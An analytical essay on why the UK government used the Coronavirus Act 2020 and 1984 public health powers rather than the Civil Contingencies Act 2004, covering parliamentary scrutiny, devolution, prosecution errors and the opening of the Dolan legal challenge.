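The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* does not require an emergency to be unforeseen. Section 19 defines an emergency by the damage an event or situation threatens. Section 21 allows ministers to act when an emergency "is about to occur", which they could hardly know without foreseeing it.

Aileen McHarg, a professor of public law at Durham Law School, told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that a pandemic clearly fell within section 19 of the Civil Contingencies Act (*Responding to Covid-19 and the Coronavirus Act 2020*, 2020). Ronan Cormacain, who appeared alongside McHarg, had gone through the Act's criteria and thought the pandemic met them all.

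In *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, Moosavian, Walker and Blick (2021) reply to Rees-Mogg that if foreseeing a danger took it outside the Act, ministers could never use the Act for a pandemic, or for any other emergency that emerges and grows. They also ask why Part 1 would encourage public bodies to spend so much time and money on planning if only wholly unpredictable events counted.

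The point about planning is weaker than it looks, because a council can prepare for a flood without knowing that one will arrive next month. Gove could have answered that he meant specific warning, not general awareness. But pandemics usually come with specific warning, because a new virus tends to spread somewhere else first. A rule against using the CCA for foreseen events would exclude nearly all pandemics, even though Parliament discussed pandemic influenza when it debated the bill that became the CCA.

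Some Conservative MPs rejected the argument too. On 23 March David Davis told the Commons that Daniel Greenberg, the Speaker's Counsel, considered the CCA's powers "absolutely appropriate for the current emergency". The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee states that one of the people responsible for drafting the Act had rejected the government's interpretation, citing speeches by Davis and Andrew Mitchell that day. That person was probably Greenberg, who used to draft legislation for the government.

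Greenberg's opinion carries some weight, but MPs heard it second-hand, and a judge would look at the words Parliament passed rather than ask the drafter what they meant. As Davis reported it, the opinion also addresses only whether the pandemic was the kind of event the CCA covers, not whether ministers could use the Act while they had a bill before the Commons.

### Does it matter that Parliament could pass a bill?

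Under Hammond's version, ministers must go to Parliament if it can act in time, even if the event is an emergency and the country badly needs new powers. This applies whether or not the event was a surprise. DHSC took this position in its written evidence to the committee. It accepted that the measures in the Coronavirus Act "were urgent" but argued that the CCA was unavailable because there was time to pass conventional legislation.

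This concession was significant because the third condition in section 21 is only that the need for the provision is urgent. If the need for these measures was urgent, they met the condition as Parliament wrote it, and DHSC needed another rule to exclude the CCA. It relied on its own summary of the triple lock, in which the third test also required that "existing legislation and other means would risk serious delay".

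The words "other means" do not appear in section 21. The phrase "serious delay" appears in the subsections on necessity and applies only where another law already exists. Officials had used it in the urgency test instead and extended it to bills that Parliament had not yet passed.

"Triple lock" is a political label that the Act does not use, and the government has defined it in several ways. The latest definition is in the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a public consultation whose questions include whether the conditions are still appropriate. This definition includes no test of whether existing legislation or other means would be enough.

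| Version | The third test |
|---|---|
| Government consultation paper of 2003, as Moosavian and colleagues describe it | Geographical proportionality, after seriousness and necessity |
| Section 21 of the CCA | The need for the provision is urgent |
| Civil Contingencies Secretariat, February 2020 | Urgency, insufficient existing legislation, and a risk of serious delay from "other means" |
| DHSC's evidence to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, 2020 | Urgency, and a risk of serious delay from existing legislation and "other means" |
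| Cabinet Office, July 2026 | The regulations are appropriate and proportionate (urgency is part of the second test) |

The committee noticed that DHSC's test for using the Civil Contingencies Act was stricter than the Act's own. It found that neither the Act nor the guidance mentioned potential legislation or time to pass it, and concluded that the choice of a new Act appeared to be political.

The committee was right that the Act does not mention potential legislation. But the Secretariat's note of 27 February, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, quotes guidance that does. Under that guidance, ministers must show that they need the powers so urgently that "it is not possible to bring forward a bill" with the usual scrutiny. If they can fast-track a bill, they must do that instead.

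The two sources discuss different texts, so they do not conflict. The committee used "this guidance" to mean the three-part summary in DHSC's evidence, which it had just quoted. Its members had probably never seen the Secretariat's note, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry did not publish until August 2025.

The Secretariat did not name the guidance it quoted. It may have been quoting the section on emergency powers in the Cabinet Office's *Emergency response and recovery* (2013), which is for the emergency services, councils and other local responders. Ready Scotland and *The Amber Book* give similar guidance, but the Cabinet Office overhauled *The Amber Book* in April 2025, so its wording may be newer than the pandemic.

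Whatever its source, the guidance could not change the law, because the courts, not the government, decide what an Act means. The CCA lets ministers issue guidance to local bodies about their planning duties under Part 1, but it gives them no such power over the conditions in Part 2.

The guidance did have some indirect force. Judges expect public bodies to follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to. If ministers had used the CCA, a claimant could have asked why they had ignored a policy of preferring a bill, and the speed of the epidemic would have been a reasonable answer. The word "must" in the guidance therefore expressed a government policy that ministers could depart from for good reason.

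Without the guidance, the government can still argue from the word "urgent", which Part 2 does not define. People often call something urgent when it cannot wait for the normal process, and the normal process for making law on this scale is an Act of Parliament. The purpose of Part 2 supports this reading, since Parliament presumably gave ministers these powers for occasions when it could not act quickly enough itself. If the committee meant that the chance of passing a bill is legally irrelevant, it went too far.

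But the argument would leave the CCA with very few uses if "in time" includes a bill that ministers rush through in days. The Act's deadlines for recalling Parliament and approving emergency regulations rely on both Houses usually being able to meet and vote within about a week. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Bill in three sitting days. If ministers could never use the CCA when Parliament could pass a bill this quickly, they could use it only when Parliament could not meet or when nobody had had time to draft a bill. Parliament seems unlikely to have written such careful rules for voting on emergency regulations if it meant them for so few cases.

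The Secretariat's note went to COBR on 2 March, when officials expected about eight weeks' notice of the peak. They considered whether the peak would be an "urgent" event, but section 21 requires the *need for the provision* to be urgent. A government that wants to slow an epidemic has to act well before the peak, so its need for powers can be urgent while the peak is still weeks away.

On 2 March ministers had no immediate use for most of the powers in the bill, and they would have struggled to argue that the need was urgent. By 23 March they were telling the whole country to stay at home. The officials' advice was reasonable when they gave it, but it did not settle the legal position three weeks later.

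### What if the 1984 Act already allowed a lockdown?

The government had a stronger argument, which Boris Johnson made in the Commons on 2 November 2020, during the second wave. He said that one of the triple lock's tests was that "there must not be existing powers elsewhere", and that the 1984 Act offered "clear powers to impose restrictions on public health grounds" (quoted in Moosavian et al.).

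This argument about necessity has a basis in section 21(6), which covers rules that ministers could make under another Act. If the 1984 Act already allowed ministers to order people to stay at home, lockdown regulations under the CCA were arguably unnecessary in the legal sense, however urgent the situation was.

The existence of the 1984 Act also fits the events better than the argument that there was time to pass a bill. Officials filled the Coronavirus Act mainly with measures that no existing law allowed, so ministers could easily have shown that those measures met the necessity test, and only their urgency was in doubt. Lockdown was clearly urgent by 23 March, but ministers may already have had the power to impose it. The 1984 Act can therefore explain why they did not use the CCA for lockdown. The time available to pass the Coronavirus Act cannot, because that Act contained no power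 to order people in England to stay at home.

The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee reported that its legal experts all thought the government had misread the Act, but the transcript of its session shows that McHarg was more guarded. McHarg said that the pandemic fell within section 19, but that ministers cannot use Part 2 if they have suitable legislation that they can use quickly enough, and that "that may have been the issue". Raphael Hogarth of the Institute for Government also thought that ministers might have worried about this provision.

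The House of Lords Constitution Committee went further in 2021 and called section 21(5), the companion subsection on rules that repeat an existing law, a "significant barrier" to using the CCA. Moosavian and colleagues disagree, partly because no minister had claimed that this subsection blocked its use. That is true only in the sense that Johnson did not cite a subsection. The rule he described to MPs is recognisably the one in subsections (5) and (6), and they quote him on it later in the same article.

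Their better reply is that section 21 does not contain the absolute rule Johnson described, under which any existing power excludes the CCA. The section lets ministers use the CCA despite an existing power if relying on that power risks delay, if it is unclear whether they can rely on it, or if it might not be effective enough.

Ministers could not have met the CCA's necessity test by arguing that the 1984 Act was too slow, because they could make regulations under it within hours. They might have met the test by arguing that it was unclear whether the 1984 Act allowed a national stay-at-home order, since they could not have obtained a court ruling in the few days they had. Regulations under the Act cannot directly impose isolation, and in March 2020 no court had decided whether such an order counted as isolation. Once the regulations were in force, several senior lawyers published criticisms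 of them, including arguments that parts of them went beyond the Act. The Court of Appeal upheld the regulations in the *Dolan* case, but not until December.

This reply is legally sound but would have been awkward to use. Ministers would have had to tell Parliament that they were unsure whether the 1984 Act allowed a lockdown, when they had already used that Act against the virus and might well need it again. They would also have had to be genuinely unsure. If government lawyers had told them that the Act was clear, ministers could not honestly have declared themselves satisfied that they had no way of finding out whether it allowed a lockdown.

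They could have avoided this difficulty by arguing that the 1984 Act was not effective enough. Breaches carried only fines, and the Act did not cover Scotland or Northern Ireland. A government that wanted one set of rules for the whole country therefore had a good case that existing legislation fell short, at least until the Coronavirus Act filled the gap on 25 March.

### How likely was a court to quash the regulations?

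No court has considered regulations under Part 2, so any estimate must rely on how judges treat similar powers. Under section 20, the person making the regulations must be "satisfied" that the conditions are met. Moosavian and colleagues criticise this wording because it does not expressly require the minister's belief to be reasonable. They compare it with the wartime detention powers in *Liversidge v Anderson* (1942), where the House of Lords declined to examine whether the Home Secretary had good grounds for detaining a man without trial.

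Moosavian and colleagues see this as a weakness in the Act's protection of liberty, but it would have reassured a minister worried about losing in court. Judges today would be less deferential than those of 1942. They would decide for themselves what "urgent" means and expect the minister to have a rational basis for the decision. But they would probably still leave ministers a good deal of room to judge whether a fast-growing epidemic met the test.

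The courts sometimes ruled against the government over its pandemic regulations. In a case brought by the children's rights charity Article 39, the Court of Appeal held that the Education Secretary had acted unlawfully by changing protections for children in care without consulting the Children's Commissioner and other bodies that represent those children's rights. But a similar challenge would have been difficult under the CCA, because the only bodies that Part 2 requires ministers to consult before making regulations are the devolved governments, and the regulations stand even if ministers do not consult them.

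The timetable would also have helped protect the government from a legal challenge. Emergency regulations last for at most 30 days, and a judicial review usually takes months. A judge could have heard an urgent case sooner, and a finding that the need was not urgent would have threatened any replacement regulations too. But by then both Houses would have voted for the regulations. Their approval could not have made unlawful regulations lawful, but it would have made a judge more reluctant to find that the country had not needed them urgently. Judges can also refuse to quash regulations they find unlawful, and since 2022 courts in England and Wales have had a statutory power to delay the effect of a quashing order.

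The risk of a successful legal challenge varied between measures. A stay-at-home order on 23 March would have had about as strong a case for urgency as emergency regulations can have. A change to NHS pension rules would have been easier to challenge, because ministers would have had to show that this particular change was urgent and proportionate. A court could have struck down a provision like that and left the rest in force.

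If a court had quashed the whole set of regulations, the government could have gone back to Parliament. Ministers themselves argued that Parliament could pass a bill in days. If they were right, the country would not have been without emergency powers for long. The Secretariat's fear of a long gap makes sense only if Parliament could not have met, which some people did fear in March 2020. Even then, ministers could have kept the draft bill ready as a backup.

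A court would probably not have struck down CCA lockdown regulations made in late March, but officials were right to mention the risk and right that an Act would be safer. Moosavian and colleagues claim that the CCA was less open to challenge than either the 1984 Act or the Coronavirus Act. They are probably right about the 1984 Act, because the CCA's powers to restrict movement are much wider. They are wrong about the Coronavirus Act's own provisions, which no court could have quashed.

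However, ministers imposed the lockdown on England through regulations rather than an Act. A court could have quashed these regulations too, and the limits of the power used to make them were uncertain. So it is hard to believe that ministers' main concern was to protect their most important measure from the courts.

Penny Mordaunt, the Paymaster General, told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that the decision not to use the CCA was legal, not political. In a follow-up letter on 21 August 2020, she said that the Coronavirus Act had given "greater legal certainty". The letter's reasons were that a court could have struck down CCA regulations, and that Parliament would have had to approve them within seven days, could have amended them, and would have had to renew them every 30 days.

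## What other reasons did the government have?

Mordaunt's four points are an odd defence of a legal decision, because only one concerns the courts. The other three are ways Parliament could have controlled the regulations. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee published her *Letter from the Paymaster General Rt Hon Penny Mordaunt MP* (2020) on 2 September, eight days before its own report. In that report, the committee called it "troubling" that a minister had given the CCA's safeguards as a reason not to use it.

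### Votes in Parliament

The letter can be read innocently, because "legal certainty" can mean confidence that a power will still exist next month as well as confidence that it will survive in court. A hospital that takes on temporarily registered nurses needs to know that they can keep working. If Parliament could not meet, CCA regulations would lapse within seven days of being laid, even if nobody challenged them in court. Mordaunt raised the possibility that Parliament might not be sitting.

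Mordaunt had little to do with the original decision. In the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) of 14 July, she said that ministers had asked her at the "11th hour" to take the bill through the Commons, and that until then she had worked only on its clauses about funerals and managing deaths. But Hallett reports that Clara Swinson, the DHSC official responsible for the Act, later gave the Inquiry the same explanation as the letter, in almost the same words. The letter therefore probably gave the department's considered position, not one minister's mistaken account.

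Matt Hancock also told the Inquiry that the time limit had counted against the CCA. He said the Act offered powers for no more than 30 days, whereas a lockdown would probably have to go on beyond that. He was wrong about the limit, because ministers can remake the regulations as often as the emergency requires. His argument also does not explain the decision of 2 March well, since ministers had not yet decided on a lockdown and the bill they chose contained no power to order one in England.

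Some critics concluded that the government was avoiding Parliament. Adam Lent, who ran a local government think tank, contrasted the CCA's monthly renewals with the Coronavirus Act's two-year life and asked, in *We have special legislation to cope with crises like Covid* (2020), whether the government "really didn't like the CCA's emphasis on scrutiny". He had no internal document to support this suggestion. The Bennett School's *The history of emergency legislation and the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) had already made a milder argument in April, that the CCA's strict limits were part of the reason the government did not use it.

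Ministers replied that a bill let Parliament consider the measures beforehand. Mordaunt told the committee that measures that restricted liberties so severely deserved "enormous parliamentary scrutiny—or as much as possible". Edward Argar, the health minister, called democratic accountability a key part of the decision.

Officials had made both kinds of argument in private. In their note of 27 February, they gave prior scrutiny as the main reason for a bill but also listed "substantial and repeated Parliamentary scrutiny" among the CCA's drawbacks, in a passage Hallett quotes. They objected that the CCA would involve Parliament too late and then too often.

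David Jones, a Conservative member of the committee, asked why the government had rushed the bill through the Commons in a day if the need was not urgent enough for the CCA. He also pointed out that the devolved governments had seen a draft almost four weeks before MPs did. Argar's answer was mostly about timing. The bill was ready only at the end of the week of 16 March, the Easter recess was about a week away, and officials expected infections in London to peak in the first or second week of April. The government did not want to recall MPs to London at the peak while telling everybody else to stay at home. Jones then asked why the Coronavirus Act lacked controls like those in the CCA. Argar listed the reviews the Act contained, but did not explain why ministers had accepted weaker controls.

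The worry about recalling Parliament was reasonable. In the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society said that MPs could not meet remotely in March 2020 and that nobody knew how easily they, or the Privy Council, could assemble. Ministers had much less reason to fear losing a vote. The government had a majority of 80, and a year later the Commons renewed the Coronavirus Act's powers by more than six to one.

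Lent's suspicion therefore goes too far as an account of 2 March. Ministers chose the only route that required both Houses to agree before they could act. But they wanted that agreement to last, and they conceded six-monthly votes only under pressure from their own backbenchers.

The ministers' reply also does not cover the lockdown. In a transcript published by the UK Parliament, one legal witness told the committee that there had been a reasonable amount of advance accountability for the Coronavirus Act but "concerningly little" for the lockdown regulations. The Commons did not vote on the regulations until 4 May, more than five weeks after they took effect. Fox thought that once MPs could meet remotely, ministers could have moved closer to the CCA's timetable while still using the 1984 Act, but had largely chosen not to. The charge that ministers avoided Parliament is easier to support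 for the rest of 2020 than for their decision to introduce a bill.

### How it would look

For the COBR meeting on 2 March, officials gave Boris Johnson a five-page script, the Cabinet Office's *Chair's Brief* (2020). It contains the frankest explanation of why they did not want to use the CCA. Officials wrote that using the Act would "only delay Parliamentary scrutiny". They added that no government had ever used such "very extreme powers", and that doing so now would "undoubtedly signal lack of grip".

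Four days earlier, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had written only that using the Act for the first time "might be seen" as an overreaction or a failure to prepare. The brief put this more firmly, but was less accurate about the Act's time limits. It said that powers taken under the Act would lapse in five days without parliamentary scrutiny. As the Secretariat's note correctly stated, Parliament has seven days to approve regulations after they are laid before it. The five-day limit applies to recalling Parliament.

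The government was due to publish its coronavirus action plan the next day, and officials were evidently concerned with showing control. Elsewhere in the Cabinet Office brief, they hoped the plan would reassure the public that "the risk is being gripped across all four nations". Using a last-resort law for the first time in the same week would have suggested the opposite. The Bennett School article notes that declarations of emergency are rare and controversial, partly because people associate them with Hitler's rise and with governments that have poor human rights records. The CCA has no separate step for declaring a state of emergency, but ministers must specify the emergency at the start of the regulations, and the press would surely have reported that as a declaration.

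The brief also shows that ministers disagreed about the bill. The business managers, who plan the government's time in Parliament, had heard about it the week before and were "not yet fully supportive". Jacob Rees-Mogg, the Leader of the Commons, in particular would have preferred to take the powers under Part 2 of the CCA. Officials did not record his reasons. He may have wanted to avoid finding several days of parliamentary time for a large bill, since the discussion was partly meant to get the business managers to support giving it that time.

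Rees-Mogg attended the meeting, and the brief suggested that he and the Leader of the Lords might want to comment on the bill. The Cabinet Office minutes record that somebody asked about using the CCA, but do not name the person.

Seventeen days later, Rees-Mogg told the Commons that the CCA "would not have worked". The legal advice may have changed his mind, but Hallett names him among the ministers who tried to reopen the decision before the first lockdown because they thought a centralised response would be more effective. He may have been publicly defending a decision he was still contesting in private, as collective Cabinet responsibility would have required. His statement is therefore good evidence of the government's public position but poor evidence of what had persuaded ministers.

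His earlier preference also fits poorly with Lent's theory, because he managed the government's business in the Commons and was still willing to use the law that required a vote every month.

The minutes record only one reason for rejecting the CCA, that there was still time to legislate, and don't show that the argument about grip influenced Johnson. But officials put that argument to him strongly on the day he made the decision, and Hallett sees in it a recurring concern about "political optics". The argument would have carried much less weight three weeks later, because few people would have seen the use of an emergency law as an overreaction once Johnson had ordered the country to stay at home.

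### Measures that suited an Act

Regulations that expire after 30 days are poorly suited to reorganising public services for a year or more. In the Cabinet Office brief, officials described the bill as a mix of new powers and easier processes, achieved by "altering legal requirements". The Secretariat had already warned that measures lasting months would probably need an Act eventually.

Argar went further, telling the committee that ministers had been advised that the CCA did not contain all the powers that went into the Coronavirus Act. He did not identify the missing powers, and there cannot have been many, because emergency regulations can do almost anything that an Act can. The clearest example is the change to criminal court hearings, because the CCA forbids ministers to alter criminal procedure. But that point appears in neither the brief nor the minutes of 2 March.

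The law professor Jeff King gave the fullest version of this argument. He told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee in 2022 that furlough, the postponement of local elections, the recruitment of health workers and the changes to mental health law "might have been done under broad and sweeping regulations". He thought an Act was better, partly because the CCA lets ministers rewrite almost any statute by regulation, whereas the Coronavirus Act gave them narrower powers to do so.

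For example, if ministers had used the CCA to move the May 2020 elections to May 2021, their regulations would have lapsed after 30 days, and they might have had to remake them about a dozen times to keep the new date in force. Furlough, which ran until September 2021, would have been worse, because employers would have been paying staff relying on a scheme whose legal basis expired every 30 days.

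Furlough, King's best example, is a reason to be glad of the Act in hindsight, but it cannot have influenced the decision of 2 March. Rishi Sunak, the Chancellor, did not announce it until 20 March. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, he told the COBR meeting that the economy might shrink by 1.6 per cent in a reasonable worst case. A government expecting a recession of that size would not have been planning to pay the wages of millions of people.

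A more mundane reason was that work on the bill was already well under way. Departments had to send their policy instructions to the drafters by the end of 2 March. Officials recommended that Johnson carry on with the bill and finalise its contents quickly, and did not include using the CCA among the options. Drafters could have turned much of the same material into regulations, but a minister who wanted the CCA would have had to ask colleagues to change course after almost a month's work.

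The practical case is convincing but limited. Many of these measures eventually needed an Act, though that did not rule out ministers using the CCA first.

### Was devolution a reason?

King's other example was the public health powers that the Coronavirus Act gave to Scotland and Northern Ireland. He thought it would have been "quite difficult" to create them through CCA regulations and "even more untenable" to renew them every month. This assumes that the devolved governments should have made their own rules. If UK ministers had used the CCA to impose one set of rules on all four nations, Scotland and Northern Ireland would not have needed those powers.

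Some of those ministers later wished they had done so. Johnson told the Inquiry that in a future pandemic there would be "considerable advantages" in treating the UK, or at least Great Britain, as "a single epidemiological unit", with no differences between England and the devolved nations. Hallett reports that he also said "we should have thought much harder about the legal basis" for the measures, because different rules in different places risked confusing the public. Simon Hart, the Welsh Secretary in 2020, said he would change this decision "more so than pretty well everything else".

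The first ministers disagreed. Mark Drakeford said the devolved governments were "inevitably closer to the ground" and more alert to local patterns of disease. Nicola Sturgeon said the CCA would have prevented the four governments from responding flexibly to a virus that spread unevenly, and would have made them less accountable to their own voters. Her point about accountability is better than her point about flexibility, because the CCA lets UK ministers make emergency regulations for a single nation or region. The rules could therefore have varied, but UK ministers would have decided how.

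Ronan Cormacain told the committee in 2020 that the pandemic met the CCA's criteria. When he returned in 2022, he still believed that ministers could have used the CCA at the very start, but he gave devolution as one of his two main reasons for preferring the other Acts. He thought it would have been "constitutionally unsound" for Westminster to make health rules for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland under the CCA.

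All of this is later reflection, and the papers from 2020 show very little sign of it. The section on the bill in the Cabinet Office brief mentions the devolved governments only because their legislatures would need to pass consent motions. Sturgeon, Drakeford and the leaders of the Northern Ireland Executive took part in the meeting on 2 March, yet the minutes record no discussion of how the CCA would affect them. Drakeford came away believing that the bill would leave the main decisions in London, as the CCA would have done. He could hardly have believed that if ministers had told him they were rejecting the CCA to protect devolution.

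The devolved governments influenced the bill's contents. Argar said they had seen a first outline by 21 February, and by 9 March officials were promising them control of its powers in their own areas. But this affected how the bill was written, and ministers already preferred the bill to the CCA.

By late March people were openly arguing about devolution, and inside the UK government it was a reason to use the CCA. Rees-Mogg and others wanted central control but did not get it. Respect for the devolved governments, or fear of a public quarrel with them, may have helped defeat the idea, but no published record shows this. Johnson's regret also fits the lockdown regulations better than the Coronavirus Act. Parliament could have included a UK-wide stay-at-home power in that Act, but ministers did not ask for one.

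Devolution was a consequence of the choice, and there is no good evidence that it was a reason for it on 2 March.

### Which reasons have the best evidence?

The best-documented reason is the burden of repeated votes. Officials raised it before the decision, Mordaunt put it in writing five months after the Act was passed, and Hancock and Swinson repeated it to the Inquiry.

The evidence is almost as strong for a second reason, that the government worried about looking unprepared. Fewer documents mention it, only two, but officials wrote both in the week of the decision, for ministers rather than the public. No minister seems to have given this reason to Parliament, which is unsurprising, since it would have meant admitting to that worry.

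The practical advantages of an Act rank third. The papers from 2020 support the general point that some measures had to last for months, but most of the detailed examples come from King and Argar, who gave them later. Devolution ranks last because there is almost no evidence for it from the time, although there is plenty of testimony.

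## How was lockdown imposed, and did it survive in court?

Ministers had defended the Coronavirus Bill as a way for Parliament to consider emergency measures before they took effect, but they imposed lockdown, the most severe measure, without a vote. On 23 March 2020 Boris Johnson told the public on television that they "must stay at home". The next day Matt Hancock told the Commons that the new measures were "not advice; they are rules" and that the police would enforce them. The requirement to stay at home did not become law until 26 March, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021).

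On that day Hancock made the Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (England) Regulations 2020 under section 45C, the domestic power in the 1984 Act. He declared them urgent under section 45R, so they took effect at once. The regulations made it an offence to leave home without a "reasonable excuse", such as buying food, exercising or travelling to work. They also banned public gatherings of more than two people and kept many businesses closed. The penalty was £60 for a first breach and doubled with each repeat, up to £960.

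For the three days between the broadcast and the regulations, the police had no general power to make people stay at home. Both Houses were still sitting on 24 and 25 March, so ministers could have asked them to approve a draft if one had been ready. Hallett raises the possibility that officials had not finished drafting the regulations when Johnson spoke.

Johnson's broadcast also differed from the law. He gave four reasons for leaving home, whereas the regulations contained a longer, open-ended list that included moving children between separated parents. He allowed one form of exercise a day, a limit that became law in Wales but never in England. On 16 April Suella Braverman, the Attorney General, warned COBR that the guidance was stricter than the law and risked "misleading the public". By then one police force had threatened to search shopping baskets for non-essential items, which it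 had no power to do. Staying two metres from others was only advice, but in a survey that the Lords committee cites, 94 per cent of people thought the law prohibited them from deliberately coming closer.

### Votes after the event

Parliament rose for Easter on 25 March, the day before Hancock made the regulations. The recess paused the 28-day deadline for a vote on them, so the government could lawfully delay that vote until 4 May, 39 days after lockdown began. The dates in this table come from the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee.

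| Regulations for England, 2020 | In force | Commons debate | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lockdown | 26 March | 4 May | 39 |
| Second amendment, easing some rules | 13 May | 10 June | 28 |
| Third amendment | 1 June | 15 June | 14 |
| Fourth amendment | 12 June | None | – |
| Face coverings on public transport | 15 June | 6 July | 21 |
| Powers for councils to close premises | 18 July | 7 September | 51 |

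The lockdown regulations were plainly urgent, but the rule on face coverings was much less so. The government first advised people to wear them on 11 May, and on 4 June it announced that they would be compulsory on public transport from 15 June. Ministers made the regulations on 14 June and laid them before Parliament the next day, when they took effect. MPs debated them on 6 July, more than a month after the announcement. Parliament usually takes weeks to approve draft regulations, but ministers could have started preparing a draft in May.

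By 3 March 2022 the UK government had laid 582 statutory instruments related to COVID-19 before Parliament. Hallett counts 118 that used the made affirmative procedure, about a fifth of the total, including the ones that imposed the lockdowns. Most of the others went through the negative procedure, which does not require a vote. The Lords committee examined the 425 instruments laid by the end of the 2019–21 session and found that only 25 had needed Parliament's approval before ministers made them.

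Witnesses to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee accepted the urgent procedure for the first lockdown. Aileen McHarg also defended it for regulations that eased the restrictions, arguing that people should get their freedom back as soon as possible. That is a good reason to ease a lockdown quickly, but it does not justify using the urgent procedure for face-covering rules. It also does not explain why ministers used the procedure on 27 September 2020 to make self-isolation a legal duty, which Hallett says people had discussed for months.

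The loose test in section 45R made the urgent procedure easy to use. The Lords committee complained that the section's notion of urgency "is not objective". It also blamed some of the rush on poor planning, which it said could not justify using the procedure.

Late debates gave MPs little to decide. When they debated the third amendment to the lockdown regulations on 15 June, the fourth was already in force, and the government replaced the regulations before MPs had debated it. Tom Hickman, a barrister and law professor at University College London, pointed out that nobody seemed to know what would happen if either House rejected an amendment that later regulations had already changed. MPs were unlikely to risk such legal chaos, so Hickman called parliamentary accountability in this period "more apparent than real".

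On 30 September the Speaker of the Commons called the government's use of its powers under the 1984 Act "totally unsatisfactory". Sir Graham Brady, a senior Conservative backbencher, had tabled an amendment that would have required votes before national rules took effect. The Speaker did not select it, but Hancock promised the same day to hold such votes on significant national measures "wherever possible". The Commons approved the November lockdown the day before it began. But on 20 December, ministers published the rules that put London and parts of the south and east of England under "Tier 4" restrictions only an hour before they came into force.

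The devolved governments also relied on urgent procedures. Scottish ministers had previously used the made affirmative procedure once or twice a year. Hallett reports that they used it more than 120 times between March 2020 and February 2022. A Scottish Parliament committee found its use unjustified in five cases, including a vaccine certification scheme that members had already debated and opposed. In Northern Ireland, departments made 83 sets of rules without the Assembly's prior approval.

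The Lords committee recommended that regulations under the 1984 Act should normally expire after three months unless both Houses renewed them, and that ministers should explain in writing why each urgent instrument was urgent. Hallett later went further, recommending that Parliament should normally approve substantial public health powers in draft, that urgent regulations should typically expire within two months, and that there should be clear criteria for urgency. The criteria are more useful than the expiry date, which would force ministers to come back to Parliament but would not have stopped them from calling the face-covering rules urgent.

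### Mistakes in the rules

The first lockdown regulations made it an offence to *leave* home without a reasonable excuse, but they did not clearly cover people who left with a good reason and then stayed out. Someone who had gone out to buy food could argue that spending the afternoon in a park afterwards was not an offence. On 22 April ministers amended the regulations to cover staying out as well.

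Raphael Hogarth of the Institute for Government thought Parliament might have caught problems like this. He noted that the police could use reasonable force to enforce some restrictions but not others, and that the original list of excuses did not mention going to a cash machine. No one can know what MPs would have noticed in a hurried debate, but publishing a draft even a day or two earlier would have given lawyers, police officers and constituents a chance to point out such gaps.

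Later changes made the law hard to follow even for the people enforcing it. Ministers amended the regulations on international travel 57 times. Police chiefs once received new legislation 16 minutes before it came into force. They and the Home Office often worked overnight on guidance for officers to use the next day. Priti Patel, then Home Secretary, told the Inquiry that this was "suboptimal at every single level".

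The public got little more notice. In September 2020 the "rule of six" made it a criminal offence to gather in larger groups. The government published the regulations 29 minutes before they took effect. Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court justice, told the Lords committee that no emergency could justify publishing such complex regulations at such short notice. That is too strict when a rule must take effect the same night to save lives, but ministers had announced this one days earlier and could have published the text sooner.

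Some people were charged under the wrong law. Gregor McGill of the Crown Prosecution Service said that the number of versions "inevitably" led to charges under regulations that ministers had already revoked. Other defendants were charged under Welsh rules for things they had done in England. Hallett reports the service's figures, which show that the charge was wrong in 532 of 2,607 prosecutions (about a fifth) under the coronavirus regulations. Prosecutors withdrew 425 of these at court.

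The record under the Coronavirus Act was worse. All 311 prosecutions were wrong, and 53 of them led to convictions that courts later overturned. Officers probably confused powers over potentially infectious people with the general lockdown. In one early case, a woman was fined £660 for "loitering" at Newcastle station, and the fine was cancelled after it emerged that the transport police had relied on a provision that applied only to infected people. Constant amendment cannot explain the errors, because Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights observed that the Act had not kept changing as the regulations had. Passing a law through Parliament therefore did not guarantee that the police would apply it correctly.

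Nobody knows how many people paid fines issued by mistake. Hallett notes that most recipients did not contest their fixed penalty notices, and the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed only contested cases.

### Did the 1984 Act allow ministers to confine healthy people?

All of this depended on the first regulations being lawful. Critics argued that they were unlawful because Parliament had never given ministers the power to confine a whole population, most of whom were healthy.

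The argument starts with judges' presumption that Parliament does not intend to remove basic liberties through vague or general words. An Act must therefore be explicit if it allows ministers to remove them. Section 45C does not mention ordering everybody to stay at home. Its examples are much narrower, and the restrictions it borrows from magistrates' powers are for people who may be infected or contaminated.

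Section 45D strengthened the critics' case because it barred regulations from directly imposing isolation or quarantine. If ministers could not use regulations to isolate an infected person without a separate decision about that person, it seems odd that they could confine tens of millions of people who might not be infected. The Lords committee noted that Parliament had last considered these powers in 2008, when it "may not have anticipated" a need to confine healthy people to their homes.

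The case for the government starts with the purpose of the same provisions, which Parliament added after the SARS outbreak of 2002–04. Section 45C covers preventing and controlling the spread of infection in general terms, and the examples it gives do not limit the power. The power would also be of limited use in an epidemic if ministers could restrict only people they knew to be infected, since people can pass on a virus before they are diagnosed. Lord Bethell, the health minister, later denied that ministers had "stretched" the Act "beyond its intended purpose".

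Both readings were reasonable in March 2020, though the critics had a stronger case on the Act's details and the government on the Act's purpose.

### The *Dolan* case

The businessman Simon Dolan challenged the regulations with Lauren Monks and a child whom the court called AB. Law & Religion UK's *COVID-19, Article 9 ECHR and judicial review* (2020) records that Mr Justice Lewis heard their arguments and, on 6 July, refused permission for a judicial review. The claimants then went to the Court of Appeal, where the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Burnett, sat with Lady Justice King and Lord Justice Singh.

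They had three main grounds:

- The 1984 Act gave ministers no power to make the regulations.
- Even if it did, ministers had used the power unlawfully under the ordinary principles of judicial review, for example by acting irrationally.
- The regulations breached rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, including freedom of religion.

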